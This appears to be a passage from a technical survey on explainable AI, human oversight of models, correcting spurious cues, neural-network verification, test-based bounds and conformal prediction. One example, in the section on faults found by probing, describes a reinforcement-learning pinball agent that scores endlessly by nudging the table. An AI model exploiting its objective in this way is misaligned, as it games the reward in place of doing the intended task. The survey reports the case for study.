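|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 s |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 s |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 s |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 s |

All three interactive formats did significantly better than plain text on both kinds of accuracy. They didn't differ significantly from one another on the first kind, and none was significantly faster than plain text in a direct comparison.

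A format could raise the score in the first column just by making people more suspicious. Nine of the ten solutions contained a mistake, so a student who rejected everything without reading would have scored 90%, better than any group. Finding the wrong step is stronger evidence, because the solutions had four to seven steps and a guess would usually miss. The graph's advantage over plain text is larger on this measure, at 19 percentage points.

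The experiment also differs greatly from everyday use of language models. The mistakes were planted, one of each of nine types, and real ones may be subtler or may affect several steps at once. The problems came from grade-school mathematics, so most of the students could presumably have solved them without help, unlike someone who checks a proof beyond her own ability. In ordinary use, most answers may well be right, which makes it harder to stay alert for the few that aren't.

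It isn't clear that interaction caused the improvement either, because the interactive versions also had colour-coded quantities, a summary of the problem and a two-column layout, all of which a printed page could offer. Zhou and colleagues also report the same test result, H(3) = 13.12, for accuracy, for finding the wrong step and for time, which is very unlikely to be right for all three. The main finding doesn't depend on that result, because the separate comparisons with plain text have their own statistics.

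Despite these reservations, the contrast with the loan study is informative. People in that study could ask as many questions as they liked, but the answers didn't bear on whether the prediction was right. The students could only move back and forth through a solution, but it contained every step they needed to judge it.

### Making people think before they accept

Some remedies change when or how people use an explanation without changing the explanation itself. Cognitive forcing functions interrupt quick acceptance of the model's answer, for example by making a person give her own answer before she sees the model's, or by making her wait for the explanation. Doctors and pilots use similar measures, such as checklists and pauses to consider another diagnosis.

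In one-off decisions, these measures have reduced uncritical acceptance more reliably than explanations have, according to *AI Watchdog*. However, Vasconcelos and colleagues note that people who faced them in a well-known experiment also rejected more of the correct predictions. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) adds that people often found the most effective versions frustrating or cumbersome, so employees at a bank that introduced one might soon start clicking through it.

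The measures also do not always work. *AI Watchdog* cites a study of 373 people who assessed the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three different forcing measures failed to reduce the influence of the AI's recommendations. The failure was clearest among people low in need for cognition, a personality trait describing how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. In the loan experiment, everyone committed to an answer first, yet people with explanations still abandoned most of their right answers when the model was wrong.

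Committing to an answer first helps by showing a person where she and the model disagree, but she still has to work out who is right. In the loan calculation above, she would find 46 disagreements but couldn't tell the 18 where she is right from the 28 where the model is. Forcing people to think is likely to help most when thinking can settle the question, as in the maze, where she could follow the path.

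A related idea is to present evidence for and against each option, so that the person doesn't simply react to a recommendation. Bansal and colleagues tried a version in which the model also explained its second choice, but only when its confidence was low. People agreed with the model less in those cases, as intended, but their final decisions didn't become significantly more accurate. The steering chatbot in the loan study had a similar purpose and didn't perform significantly better than the ordinary one.

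Explanations might have to differ from person to person. Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, reanalysed two experiments on loans and hiring with 242 participants. When the model was wrong and had low confidence, people low in need for cognition copied its mistake about 28% of the time if they saw rules or summaries of the model's general behaviour, and 11% of the time if they saw explanations of the single prediction. Among people high in need for cognition, the single-prediction explanations raised the rate from 17% to about 24%.

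It is too early to design an interface around this result, which rests on 133 decisions and is only just significant (p = 0.041). Cau and Spano's regression also implies that in the hiring task, people low in need for cognition copied about 81% of such mistakes when they saw the general summaries. That is hard to reconcile with an overall figure of 28%.

A more promising approach is to split an answer into parts that people can check separately. *AI Watchdog* describes a tool that broke data analyses into smaller goals, listed the assumptions behind them, and let users edit both. The tool made users better at checking and correcting the results. A loan assistant could similarly list the income, existing debts and repayment history behind its prediction, with a link to the document that supports each one. An employee could then catch a misread payslip in a minute, but still couldn't check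 whether the customer will stay employed.

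## Finding and correcting faults by probing

An employee can check whether the model breaks the bank's policy even if she can't tell whether a customer will repay. When she changed the approved applicant's income to low and kept the loan small, the model still approved the loan. This one result proves that the model breaks the policy, no matter how many other customers it handles correctly.

Proving there is no breach is much harder. If she had started from an applicant with a large loan, the same question would have led to a refusal and the model would have looked compliant. With 30 yes/no features, there are $2^{29}$ low-income profiles, more than 500 million. If the model wrongly approved only one of them, a million random probes would have about a 0.2% chance of finding it.

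Passed probes amount to a proof only if they cover every case or if some further assumption covers the rest. Suppose the bank knows that improving a feature never turns an approval into a refusal. It then has to test only the strongest possible low-income applicant, because if the model refuses her, it must refuse everyone else with a low income. One probe is enough, even with 30 features. But the assumption is itself a claim about every input, so someone has to prove it or build it into the model. (Random probes can also support a statistical bound, which is weaker than a proof.)

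### Snow, a copyright tag and a blue border

In the two best-known faults of this kind, an image classifier made mostly correct predictions for a bad reason. Ribeiro and colleagues created the first deliberately by training a classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies on 20 photos, chosen so that every wolf had snow in the background and no husky did. On 60 more photos, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom.

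They then showed ten predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. The classifier got two wrong, a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. At first, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a cue it might be using. After they saw LIME explanations of the same photos, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The change is large, but no control group looked at the photos twice without explanations, and the two mistakes were already evidence that the classifier relied on snow. Biecek and Samek describe the fault as something LIME revealed and don't mention that it was deliberate.

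*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photos. It used heat maps from layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards through a model and divides its output among the pixels. For certain horse photos, the heat map of a neural network covered the horse and rider, while that of an older type of classifier was brightest in the lower left corner, where there was a copyright tag. About a fifth of the horse photos had such a tag, and nobody had planted it for the experiment.

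The heat map only suggested the fault, and Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed it by editing photos and rerunning the classifiers. Cutting out the tag made the older classifier much less confident about horses but hardly changed the neural network's decision. When they pasted the tag onto a photo of a Ferrari, the older classifier's answer switched from "car" to "horse".

The neural network also had a fault, which people missed when they inspected heat maps for all 20 classes because there were too many maps to study closely. SpRAy, a program that sorts heat maps into groups of similar ones, revealed it. One group for aeroplanes was brightest at the edges of the picture. Software had padded the photos to make them square, and the padding around aeroplanes was mostly plain blue, so the network had learned to use it to recognise aeroplanes.

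The name "Clever Hans" comes from a horse that seemed to understand questions. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans was reading the questioner's facial expressions and failed when he couldn't see the face. *The "Horse" Inside* (2016), a paper about software that analyses music, points out that comparing the software's outputs with a dataset's labels can't show whether it has really solved the problem or is using a similar trick.

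Sometimes people can reasonably disagree about whether a trick is a fault. Lapuschkin and colleagues also studied a network that played Atari Pinball. Its heat maps did not highlight the flippers, because it had learned to score endlessly by nudging the table. That is a good strategy for a high score, but a real pinball machine would tilt and end the turn.

### Faults that nobody suspects

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations reveal a fault to someone who doesn't know what to look for. They planted three cues in image data: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. In one dataset, they put the tag on the hand X-rays of all children who hadn't reached puberty. To check whether a model had learned a cue, they added it to images from other classes and measured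 how often the prediction switched to the cue's class. They counted a model as faulty if this happened more than 85% of the time, and as sound if it happened less than 10% of the time for every cue.

When an image contained the tag, the heat maps of faulty models highlighted it, but those of sound models often did too, even though sound models did not use the tag. The blurred background was hard to detect even for someone who knew about it.

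If an image doesn't contain the tag, a heat map can't point to it. The fault may still affect the heat map, since three of the four methods gave only weakly similar maps for sound and faulty models on X-rays without the tag. But a user normally has only one model, and so has nothing to compare its maps with.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). One of the two groups received a warning about possible misleading cues. The table gives the median ratings.

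| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat map (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that only TCAV led people to reject the faulty model, and only when they had been warned. The medians allow a slightly milder conclusion, since even without a warning, people with heat maps or TCAV rated the faulty model a point lower than the sound one, while people without explanations rated the two the same. But a rating in the middle of the scale probably wouldn't keep a faulty model out of a hospital. TCAV's success is also of limited use, because it measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept that the user has to name, such as stripes, and someone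 who suspects nothing won't think of testing for it.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on this task and argues that some may be effective even when the cue is unknown.

It seems to help if people know the correct rule. Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, told 17 students the right rule for classifying tiny black-and-white images, then showed them the same sequence of predictions with different explanations. Without explanations, 35% believed the model had learned the rule. This rose to 65% when the explanations came to match the rule and fell to 12% when they never did. The study is very small, but the students were in a similar position to a bank employee who knows the policy and sees "good history and small loan" as the reason for an approval.

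Evidence since 2025 is similar. In the CHIVE experiments, edited prompts revealed causes of behaviour that nobody had planted, while tools for reading activations didn't help. The students in the study by Zhou and colleagues had an easier task, because each planted mistake appeared on the screen as a wrong step. A hidden cue is harder to find because it often produces the right answer. Biecek and Samek also cite a 2025 study by Kauffmann and colleagues, who found that models trained without labels can group images by irrelevant features such as text logos, so these faults aren't limited to classifiers.

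### How a correction reaches the model

Once a user has found a fault, she needs some way to change the model. Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, let users do this by editing the explanation itself. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (2022) describes explanatory debugging as the first framework to make explicit use of explanations in this way. The prototype, EluciDebug, sorts messages about hockey and baseball using naive Bayes, a method that multiplies the probabilities of the words in a message. For word $n$ and class $c$, the probability is

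$$\Pr(w_n \mid c) = \frac{p_{nc} + F_{nc}}{\sum_x p_{xc} + \sum_x F_{xc}}$$

where $F_{nc}$ is the number of times the word occurs in the training messages for that class, and $p_{nc}$ is a number of imaginary extra occurrences, normally 1.

The user sees each word's probability as a bar and can drag it up or down, which changes $p_{nc}$. Suppose the vocabulary has 10 words, the hockey messages contain 90 words in total, and two of these are "ice". If $p_{nc}$ is 1 for every word, the probability of "ice" is $3/100$. If the user drags the bar for "ice" up until its $p_{nc}$ is 11, the probability becomes $13/110$, about 12%. As more training messages arrive, the program raises $p_{nc}$ too, so that the correction keeps its weight.

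In a 30-minute experiment with 77 people, one group could label messages and edit words, and the other could only label. The first group labelled 47 messages on average and the second 182. The word editors ended up with better classifiers, averaging an F1 score (which combines two kinds of accuracy and runs from 0 to 1) of 0.85 against 0.77. But those classifiers used only a small set of words. When Kulesza and colleagues recalculated the results using every word in the labelled messages, the label-only group was ahead, by 0.94 to 0.87. Editing words achieved more per action, but labelling was so quick here that people could make up the difference by labelling more messages.

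Neural networks have no word probabilities to edit. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, instead add a penalty during training for relying on features that a person has marked as irrelevant. Training minimises

$$L = -\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log \hat y_{nk} + \lambda_1 \sum_{n,d}\left(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k \log \hat y_{nk}\right)^2 + \lambda_2\sum_i \theta_i^2$$

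The first term penalises wrong answers. Here $y_{nk}$ is 1 if example $n$ belongs to class $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $\hat y_{nk}$ is the predicted probability. In the second term, $A_{nd}$ is 1 if someone has marked feature $d$ as irrelevant for example $n$, and the derivative measures how much the output responds to a tiny change in that feature. The third term keeps the network's weights $\theta_i$ small. Because the second term covers only tiny changes, a larger change to a marked feature could still affect the output even when the penalty is low.

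CAIPI, a method by Teso and Kersting, turns a user's corrections into new training examples, so it works with any type of model. The model predicts a label for an example, and LIME explains the prediction. If the label is right but the explanation is wrong, the user marks the parts that shouldn't count. CAIPI then makes copies of the example with different values for those parts, gives the copies the same label, and retrains the model.

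This can backfire when the label is wrong. Suppose the employee reviews a customer with a good history, a low income and a small loan, whom the loan model approves. She knows that loan size shouldn't exempt anyone from the policy, so she marks it as irrelevant. CAIPI then adds a copy of this customer with a large loan, also labelled "approve". A model that learns from both will approve people with good histories and low incomes whatever the size of the loan, so it will break the policy in more cases. She should have changed the label to "refuse", which CAIPI also allows.

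Additive models are the easiest to correct, because a person can change one term directly without retraining. Without the guarantor, the loan model's score is $2H + I + L$, and the model approves a loan if the score is at least 3. Deleting $L$ gives the repaired model.

Choosing the new value may be harder. Ross and colleagues retell a case from Caruana and colleagues (2015), whose model for pneumonia patients learned that asthma lowers the risk of readmission to hospital, because patients with asthma in the records had received better care. In an additive model, a developer could set the asthma term to zero, or to a positive value that a doctor considers reasonable. But the positive value would rest on the doctor's judgement, and the edited model would probably look less accurate on the old records, which reflect the extra care.

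### What correction gains and what it costs

Corrected models did better on data where the misleading cue no longer worked, sometimes by a lot.

| Task | Correction | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages on atheism and Christianity (Ribeiro and colleagues) | Deleting misleading words by hand | 57.3% | 69.0% |
| Handwritten digits with a grey patch (Ross and colleagues) | Training penalty on the patch | 55% | about 96% |
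| Clothing images with a similar patch (Teso and Kersting) | One counterexample per training image | 48% | 82% |

The digit and clothing experiments are favourable cases. The shade of a patch in one corner revealed the class during training but was random in the test, and the corrections identified the patch perfectly. Teso and Kersting simulated the user who makes the corrections, and acknowledge that corrections from real users may be incomplete or wrong.

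Ribeiro and colleagues asked crowd workers with no expertise in machine learning to delete words that seemed unrelated to religion from the explanations of the newsgroup classifier. Three rounds took less than 11 minutes in total, and the resulting classifiers did much better on the new web pages, which the workers had never seen. Workers who saw documents selected to cover the most important words improved the classifier more than those who saw randomly chosen ones.

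Users can also repair learned programs. *Interactive Program Synthesis for Modeling Collaborative Physical Activities from Narrated Demonstrations* (2025) reports that 20 users increased the completeness of such programs by 16.7% on average, mostly with a single round of feedback. The standard deviation was 18.5, so some users probably improved their programs very little.

Removing a model's reliance on a misleading cue can lower its accuracy on data that still contains the cue. With Ribeiro and colleagues' hand-cleaned data, accuracy on the original newsgroup test set fell from 94.0% to 88.6%. Choosing between the two classifiers by that score would have meant picking the one that did worse on new web pages. For the same reason, a developer can't simply set the strength of Ross and colleagues' penalty by accuracy on held-out data with the same cue. They recommend making the first two terms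 of the loss roughly equal in size, and warn that if the penalty is far too strong, the network does no better than guessing.

### Substitutes and wrong corrections

A model that can no longer use one cue may turn to another. Ross and colleagues demonstrated this with small coloured images that either of two rules could classify equally well. In one class, the four corners had the same colour and three pixels in the top row all had different colours, while in the other class neither was true. The network always learned the corner rule. When they penalised reliance on the corners, it switched to the top row. If the top row had also been a coincidence, the correction would have replaced one fault with another. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024) cites a study by Li and colleagues in which reducing a model's reliance on one shortcut increased its reliance on others.

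Ross and colleagues also use this behaviour when nobody knows which cue is misleading. They train a series of networks, each with a penalty on the features that earlier ones relied on most, and an expert picks the network with the most sensible reasons. On the digits, one extra round restored normal accuracy without any human annotations, but by the last round some reliance on the patches had returned. The method also requires an expert who can recognise sensible reasons.

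Users can be wrong about what is irrelevant. Kulesza and colleagues warn that feedback may make predictions worse, so EluciDebug has an unlimited undo function. Ross and colleagues chose a penalty over a ban partly because people's marks may be imprecise. According to *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes* (2025), Dasgupta and Sabato proved in 2020 that for one kind of feature feedback, the learner's total mistakes stay below a limit that depends on how often the teacher departs from the rules of the exchange. This result limits the damage from bad corrections but doesn't show which mistakes the learner will make.

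Even an accurate correction can leave the breach in place. Suppose the bank's records also contain the repayment period, and small loans always have short ones. The bank removes loan size and retrains the model on its old records. The new model approves people with a good history and either a high income or a short repayment period. Every customer in the records gets the same decision as before. The employee can confirm that changing the loan size never changes a decision, but the model still lends to people with low incomes. She has to ask her original question about income again to find this out.

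## Guarantees about how a model behaves

When the employee asks about income again, they can tell that the retrained loan model is in breach because they know exactly what counts as a breach. Nobody can guarantee a model's behaviour without that knowledge, so the first step is to write a specification.

### What "correct" can mean

People call an output correct in three senses. It can match a fact that someone knows or will find out, such as whether a customer repaid. It can follow a written rule, such as the bank's policy. Or it can be reasonable, meaning that competent people would accept it.

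Written rules are the easiest to state exactly. Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation*, write a specification as a precondition $\varphi$, which picks out a set of inputs, and a postcondition $\psi$, which picks out the acceptable outputs. A model $f$ meets the specification if every input in $\varphi$ gets an output in $\psi$:

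$$f(\varphi) \subseteq \psi$$

For the bank's policy, $\varphi$ is the set of four low-income profiles and $\psi$ contains only "refuse". The repaired loan model meets this specification and the original doesn't.

The requirement that a prediction match what the customer later does is also precise, but no program can prove in advance that a model meets it. The bank can only wait, count the mistakes and estimate how often they happen.

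Reasonableness is much harder to define. Suppose a patient asks a chatbot whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood-pressure tablets. A useful answer has to be true, apply to the tablets she takes and be clear enough for her to act on. Rules could cover parts of this, such as never recommending more than the maximum daily dose, but an answer that recommends nothing meets that rule. If a second rule requires the chatbot to mention a pharmacist, "Ask your pharmacist" meets both rules, whatever the question.

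A rule can also be exact but wrong. For example, a rule might require that a diagnosis stay the same when only the patient's gender or race changes. Biecek and Samek cite a 2024 study in which GPT-4 broke this rule in 37% of paired clinical cases. Some of its errors reflected old prejudices, such as overestimating how common hepatitis B is in Asian patients. But a model that always obeyed the rule would make other mistakes, because sex matters for some diagnoses.

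A hospital could replace the judgement with a measurable requirement, for example that two out of three doctors accept at least 95% of the answers. This requirement is exact, and doctors can test it on a sample. But no program can prove that the model meets it, because nobody has a formula for what the doctors will accept.

### Proofs for every input in a set

The bank's policy is what Singh and colleagues call a global property, because it isn't tied to one example input. Global properties give stronger guarantees, but they are hard to write for photos and text, where individual features have no clear meaning, so researchers often prove local properties instead. If a network correctly classifies a photo as a car, for instance, they might prove that it still does so after any rotation of up to a few degrees. There are infinitely many such rotations, so testing could not cover them all. However,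 the proof applies only to that photo and its rotations, not to other photos of cars.

The best public evidence of what programs can prove about neural networks comes from an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 tools and 30 groups of problems. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranks seven tools on 25 groups. A program called α,β-CROWN won both years. In the main part of the 2026 competition, it settled 3,164 of 3,373 cases, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

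The next table shows its results on some of the problems and gives the size of the networks in parameters, or weights.

| Task | Parameters | Cases | Proved | Counterexample found | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn advice to avoid aircraft collisions (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classification (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Photos in 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
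| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Photos, with a vision transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Photos, with VGG-16 | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Programs have become much faster on the older problems. The aircraft networks have only five inputs, which describe the aircraft's state, yet the original proofs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 cases with a limit of about two minutes per case.

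The difficulty of verifying a network doesn't depend on size alone. VGG-16 is the largest network in the competition, but some of the properties to be verified for it allow only a single pixel to change. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, yet α,β-CROWN failed to settle 77 cases in which each pixel could change by at most 1/255 of its range. The designers had left out the easiest cases. The transformers also classify only about 60% of ordinary test photos correctly. Open language models with over a hundred billion parameters are roughly a thousand times larger than VGG-16.

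A network can look less robust than it is if the program checking it runs out of time. Kaulen contributed six image classifiers that he had trained to resist small changes. One had an accuracy of 83.5% on small photos, and α,β-CROWN proved that its answer was right and stable for 66.0% of 10,000 test photos. A wider version of the network had an accuracy of 85.4%, and the program proved this for 60.3% of the photos. It ran out of time on 6.6% of the photos for the first network and 14.3% for the second. If it had proved all of those, the totals would have been 72.6% and 74.6%, so the wider network could be the more robust of the two.

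Such percentages combine proof with sampling. Each photo in the 66.0% has its own proof, but for a new photo the figure is only an estimate of the chance that a proof will succeed.

Verifiers can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools received at least one penalty for an incorrect result or a missing counterexample. Agate had 955, mostly because of a late bug in how it wrote out its counterexamples, while α,β-CROWN had one. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance. When two tools disagree, the one reporting a violation must produce an input that demonstrates it, so a false proof can go unnoticed if nobody finds such an input. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs of all 200 cases, compared with the winner's 123. Those proofs may be correct, but false ones would be hard to detect because the designers had removed the cases with known counterexamples.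 ACT also had ten penalties on other problems.

Rounding causes a subtler problem. Many verifiers reason about exact numbers, but the computer that runs the network rounds at every step, and different machines may round differently. If an output lies very close to the limit, the network can violate a property that a verifier correctly proved for exact arithmetic. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require tools to produce proofs that others can check. Such proofs would help with bugs in the verifier, but they would help with rounding only if they covered the arithmetic that the computer uses.

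Of the systems in the competition, the sentence classifiers are the most similar to the medical chatbot. One of them works on medical questions and could serve as a filter in front of a larger system. A separate program first turns each sentence into 30 numbers. The designers reworded each sentence in many ways, took the smallest box in this 30-dimensional space that contained all the versions, and checked whether the classifier gives the right label everywhere in the box. It fails this check for 61% of the boxes. Some of these failures may be harmless, since a point in the box need not correspond to any real sentence. Even when the classifier passes, a new rewording may fall outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply. A perfect filter still wouldn't make the chatbot's answers useful.

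One might want to guarantee that the language model itself has some property for every text up to a certain length. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains why this is infeasible for a program that has access only to the model's outputs. A vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces allows about $10^{47}$ texts of ten pieces, and in the worst case the program has to try them all, since any text it skips could be the exception. The paper concludes that the claim has to concern a set of texts with a definite structure. For example, questions of the form "Can I take X with Y?" with a list of 1,000 medicines make a million texts. Someone could run the model on all of them, but would still need to know which answers are acceptable.

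Programs that analyse the model's parameters don't have to run the model on every text. But *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that the best verifiers can usually handle large networks only by using methods that sometimes fail to prove a true property.

Another approach is to limit how fast a model's output can change as its input changes. According to *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, two drawbacks are that the limit applies to distances between the numbers that represent texts, not between the texts themselves, and that the bounds get looser with every layer. The limit can also prevent the model from concentrating on the few words that matter, such as a "not" that should reverse a medical chatbot's answer.

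### What passed tests establish

A bank or hospital that can't get a proof can test the model on random cases. If a fault affects a share $p$ of all cases, then $n$ independent tests all miss it with probability

$$(1-p)^n$$

If a fault affects 1% of cases, 100 random tests will all miss it with probability $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$. The speech-to-text model Whisper invented sentences in about 1% of transcripts, so someone who checked 100 random transcripts against the recordings would have had more than a one-in-three chance of finding no invented sentences.

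To establish with 95% confidence that a model's fault rate is below 1%, the model has to pass 299 tests without a failure, because 299 is the smallest $n$ for which $0.99^n$ is at most 0.05. The 95% confidence means that a model with a fault rate of 1% or more would pass all 299 tests at most one time in twenty, not that the model has a 95% probability of being good. A tester who wants to allow one failure has to plan for 473 tests. For a limit of one fault in 10,000 cases, the model has to pass 29,956 tests without a failure.

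The calculation applies to a language model as well as the loan model, because it doesn't depend on a model's size or how it works, but it does depend on how the tester chooses her cases. Suppose people with good histories, low incomes and small loans make up 1% of the bank's applicants. A random sample of 299 applicants will probably include some of them and reveal the breach. If the tester takes her cases from a branch in a rich district, where such applicants are rare, the model may pass all 299 tests and she would learn almost nothing about the other branches.

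The tester also needs to recognise faults. If a doctor overlooks half of a chatbot's mistakes, a fault rate of 1% looks like 0.5%, and the probability that she finds no mistakes in 299 answers rises from 5% to 22%. Similarly, if a developer fixes each failure and reruns the same cases, the model will eventually pass them all, whatever its fault rate on new cases.

A model with a low average fault rate can also work badly for one group. A fault rate of 1% could mean that the model never fails for 98% of people and fails half the time for the rest. Whisper's invented sentences, for example, were a greater problem for people with aphasia, a language disorder, because the model filled their long pauses with words they hadn't said. A tester would need a separate sample of their recordings to find out how often it fails for them.

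### Sets of answers that usually include the right one

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, lets a model return several answers and guarantees how often the right one is among them.

Suppose the bank has a second model, which estimates each applicant's probabilities of repaying on time, repaying late and defaulting. The bank wants sets of outcomes that include the true outcome 90% of the time.

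1. It takes 99 past customers whose outcomes it knows and whom it didn't use in training. These are the calibration cases.
2. It gives each of them a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model had assigned to the outcome that occurred. A high score means that the outcome was a surprise.
3. It sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes the 90th. Suppose this is 0.80.
4. For a new applicant, it includes every outcome that would have a score of 0.80 or less, which means a probability of at least 0.20.

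An applicant with probabilities of 0.70, 0.22 and 0.08 gets the set "on time or late". One with 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02 gets only "on time". If the probabilities are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, the set is all three outcomes, so it is certain to contain the true outcome but doesn't help anyone decide.

The reason for choosing the 90th score is simple. If the new applicant comes from the same population as the 99 others, her score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among the 100 scores. Her set includes the true outcome exactly when her rank is 90 or lower, which has a probability of 90% (or slightly more if there are ties). In general, with $n$ calibration cases and a permitted error rate of $\alpha$, the bank takes the score with rank

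$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. Nothing in the argument requires the model to be any good. A poor model simply produces larger sets.

The 90% is an average over applicants and over the possible choices of calibration cases. With only 99 calibration cases, the true rate for a given bank typically differs from 90% by about 3 percentage points. The rate can vary much more between groups of applicants. If the sets are right for 95% of salaried applicants and 70% of self-employed ones, and one applicant in five is self-employed, the average is still 90%. The bank can calibrate each group separately if it has enough cases, but it can't do this for each person.

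An employee could easily misread the guarantee when the set contains a single outcome. Suppose half of all sets contain all three outcomes. Those sets are never wrong, so the 10% of sets that are wrong all fall in the other half. The smaller sets, which people want to act on, are therefore right only 80% of the time.

The guarantee also fails when the population changes. Suppose 5% of customers default in normal times, and the sets are right for 40% of them and 93% of the others, which gives about 90% overall. If a recession raises the share of defaults to 20%, the sets are right only about 82% of the time, even if the rates within each group stay the same. A bank also learns the outcomes only of people it lent to, so the calibration cases are past borrowers, while the new cases are applicants, including many the bank would have refused.

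Mohri and Hashimoto adapted the method to text in 2024. Their software splits a language model's answer into separate claims, scores each one and deletes those below a threshold. It chooses the threshold from calibration answers that people have checked, so that all the remaining claims are right in a chosen share of answers, such as 90%. In the ibuprofen example, this could remove an invented drug interaction. It could also remove a true warning that the patient needed, because the guarantee covers only the claims that remain, and an empty answer counts as correct.

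Two tools in the verification competition, NNV and n2v, can also use conformal prediction on networks too large for their other methods, but the result is then a statement with some probability of error, not a proof.

### Five levels of evaluation

How much evidence a passed test provides depends on where its cases came from. Biecek and Samek rank tests on five levels, plus a level 0 for models that nobody has evaluated for their current use. The right-hand column of the next table matches each level with the guarantees above.

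| Level | Cases | What a good result supports |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nothing |
| 1 | The training data | Nothing about new cases without strong assumptions about the data |
| 2 | A random sample set aside from the same data | A test-based bound or conformal sets for a population like the one in the data |
| 3 | Another period, region or device | The same guarantees for that period, region or device |
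| 4 | Cases that someone chose to make the model fail, without seeing its internals | No failure rate, though any failure is a definite counterexample |
| 5 | The same, with full access to the model | As at level 4, but this access also allows a verifier to attempt a proof |

Level 0 includes a model that did well on one task and now performs another. Biecek and Samek contrast news reports of language models passing bar exams with a 2024 study in which ChatGPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and LLaMA 2 invented court cases in 69% to 88% of legal queries. These models are old, but it would also be a mistake to infer from a newer model's exam results that it answers legal queries reliably, because the exam tests a different task.

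Levels 4 and 5 matter most when people benefit from a model's mistakes. Biecek and Samek give the example of an insurance model whose users may understate their mileage to get a lower price. With the loan model, a customer with a low income who wants a large loan could learn that the model approves small ones and apply for two. Even if small-loan approvals made up only 1% of a random sample last year, the share could rise quickly once people know about them, and then neither the test-based bound nor the conformal sets would remain valid.

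The levels aren't ordered by how strong the guarantees are. A level 3 test with 20 cases supports a much weaker bound than a level 2 test with 3,000.

### Can proofs cover general-purpose systems?

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (May 2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and colleagues propose quantitative guarantees for powerful AI systems, for example that the probability of a certain harm stays below a stated limit. Such a guarantee requires three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world. A specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof that others can check, showing that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

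Unlike the guarantees in the competition, this one covers the consequences of outputs as well as the outputs themselves. For software that controls an insulin pump, the world model would describe how doses change a patient's blood sugar, and the specification might require that blood sugar stay within a safe range with a probability of 99.99%. The verifier would have to show that the software's doses achieve this.

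The main objection is that nobody can prove that the world model is correct. Andrew Dickson argued later in 2024 that a proof is about symbols, and that people shouldn't expect strong guarantees about what AI systems do in the physical world. An infection, for example, can make a patient's body respond less to insulin. If the pump's world model omits this, the proof is still valid, but the patient may be harmed. Engineers can test the world model, but then the guarantee is no stronger than the tests. If the verifier limits the risk to one in a million, and there is a 1% chance that the world model is badly wrong, the total risk could be as high as about 1%.

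Nobody can prove that the specification is right either. "Blood sugar stays in a safe range" is a good description of what a pump is for, but a general-purpose chatbot has no comparable description because people use it for tasks that its developers never considered. For the ibuprofen question alone, the world model would have to cover the patient's body, the medicines and what she does after reading the answer. A capable system might also meet an imperfect specification in a way that the people who wrote it would have rejected.

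Supporters can reply that the world model doesn't need to be proved. Engineers certify aircraft using unproved models of air and metal. A formal guarantee at least makes its assumptions explicit, so other people can test and dispute them. To allow for errors in the world model, Bengio and colleagues suggested in 2024 that a system consider many theories that fit the data and judge an action by the most worrying one that is still plausible. This helps only if at least one of those theories is close to the truth.

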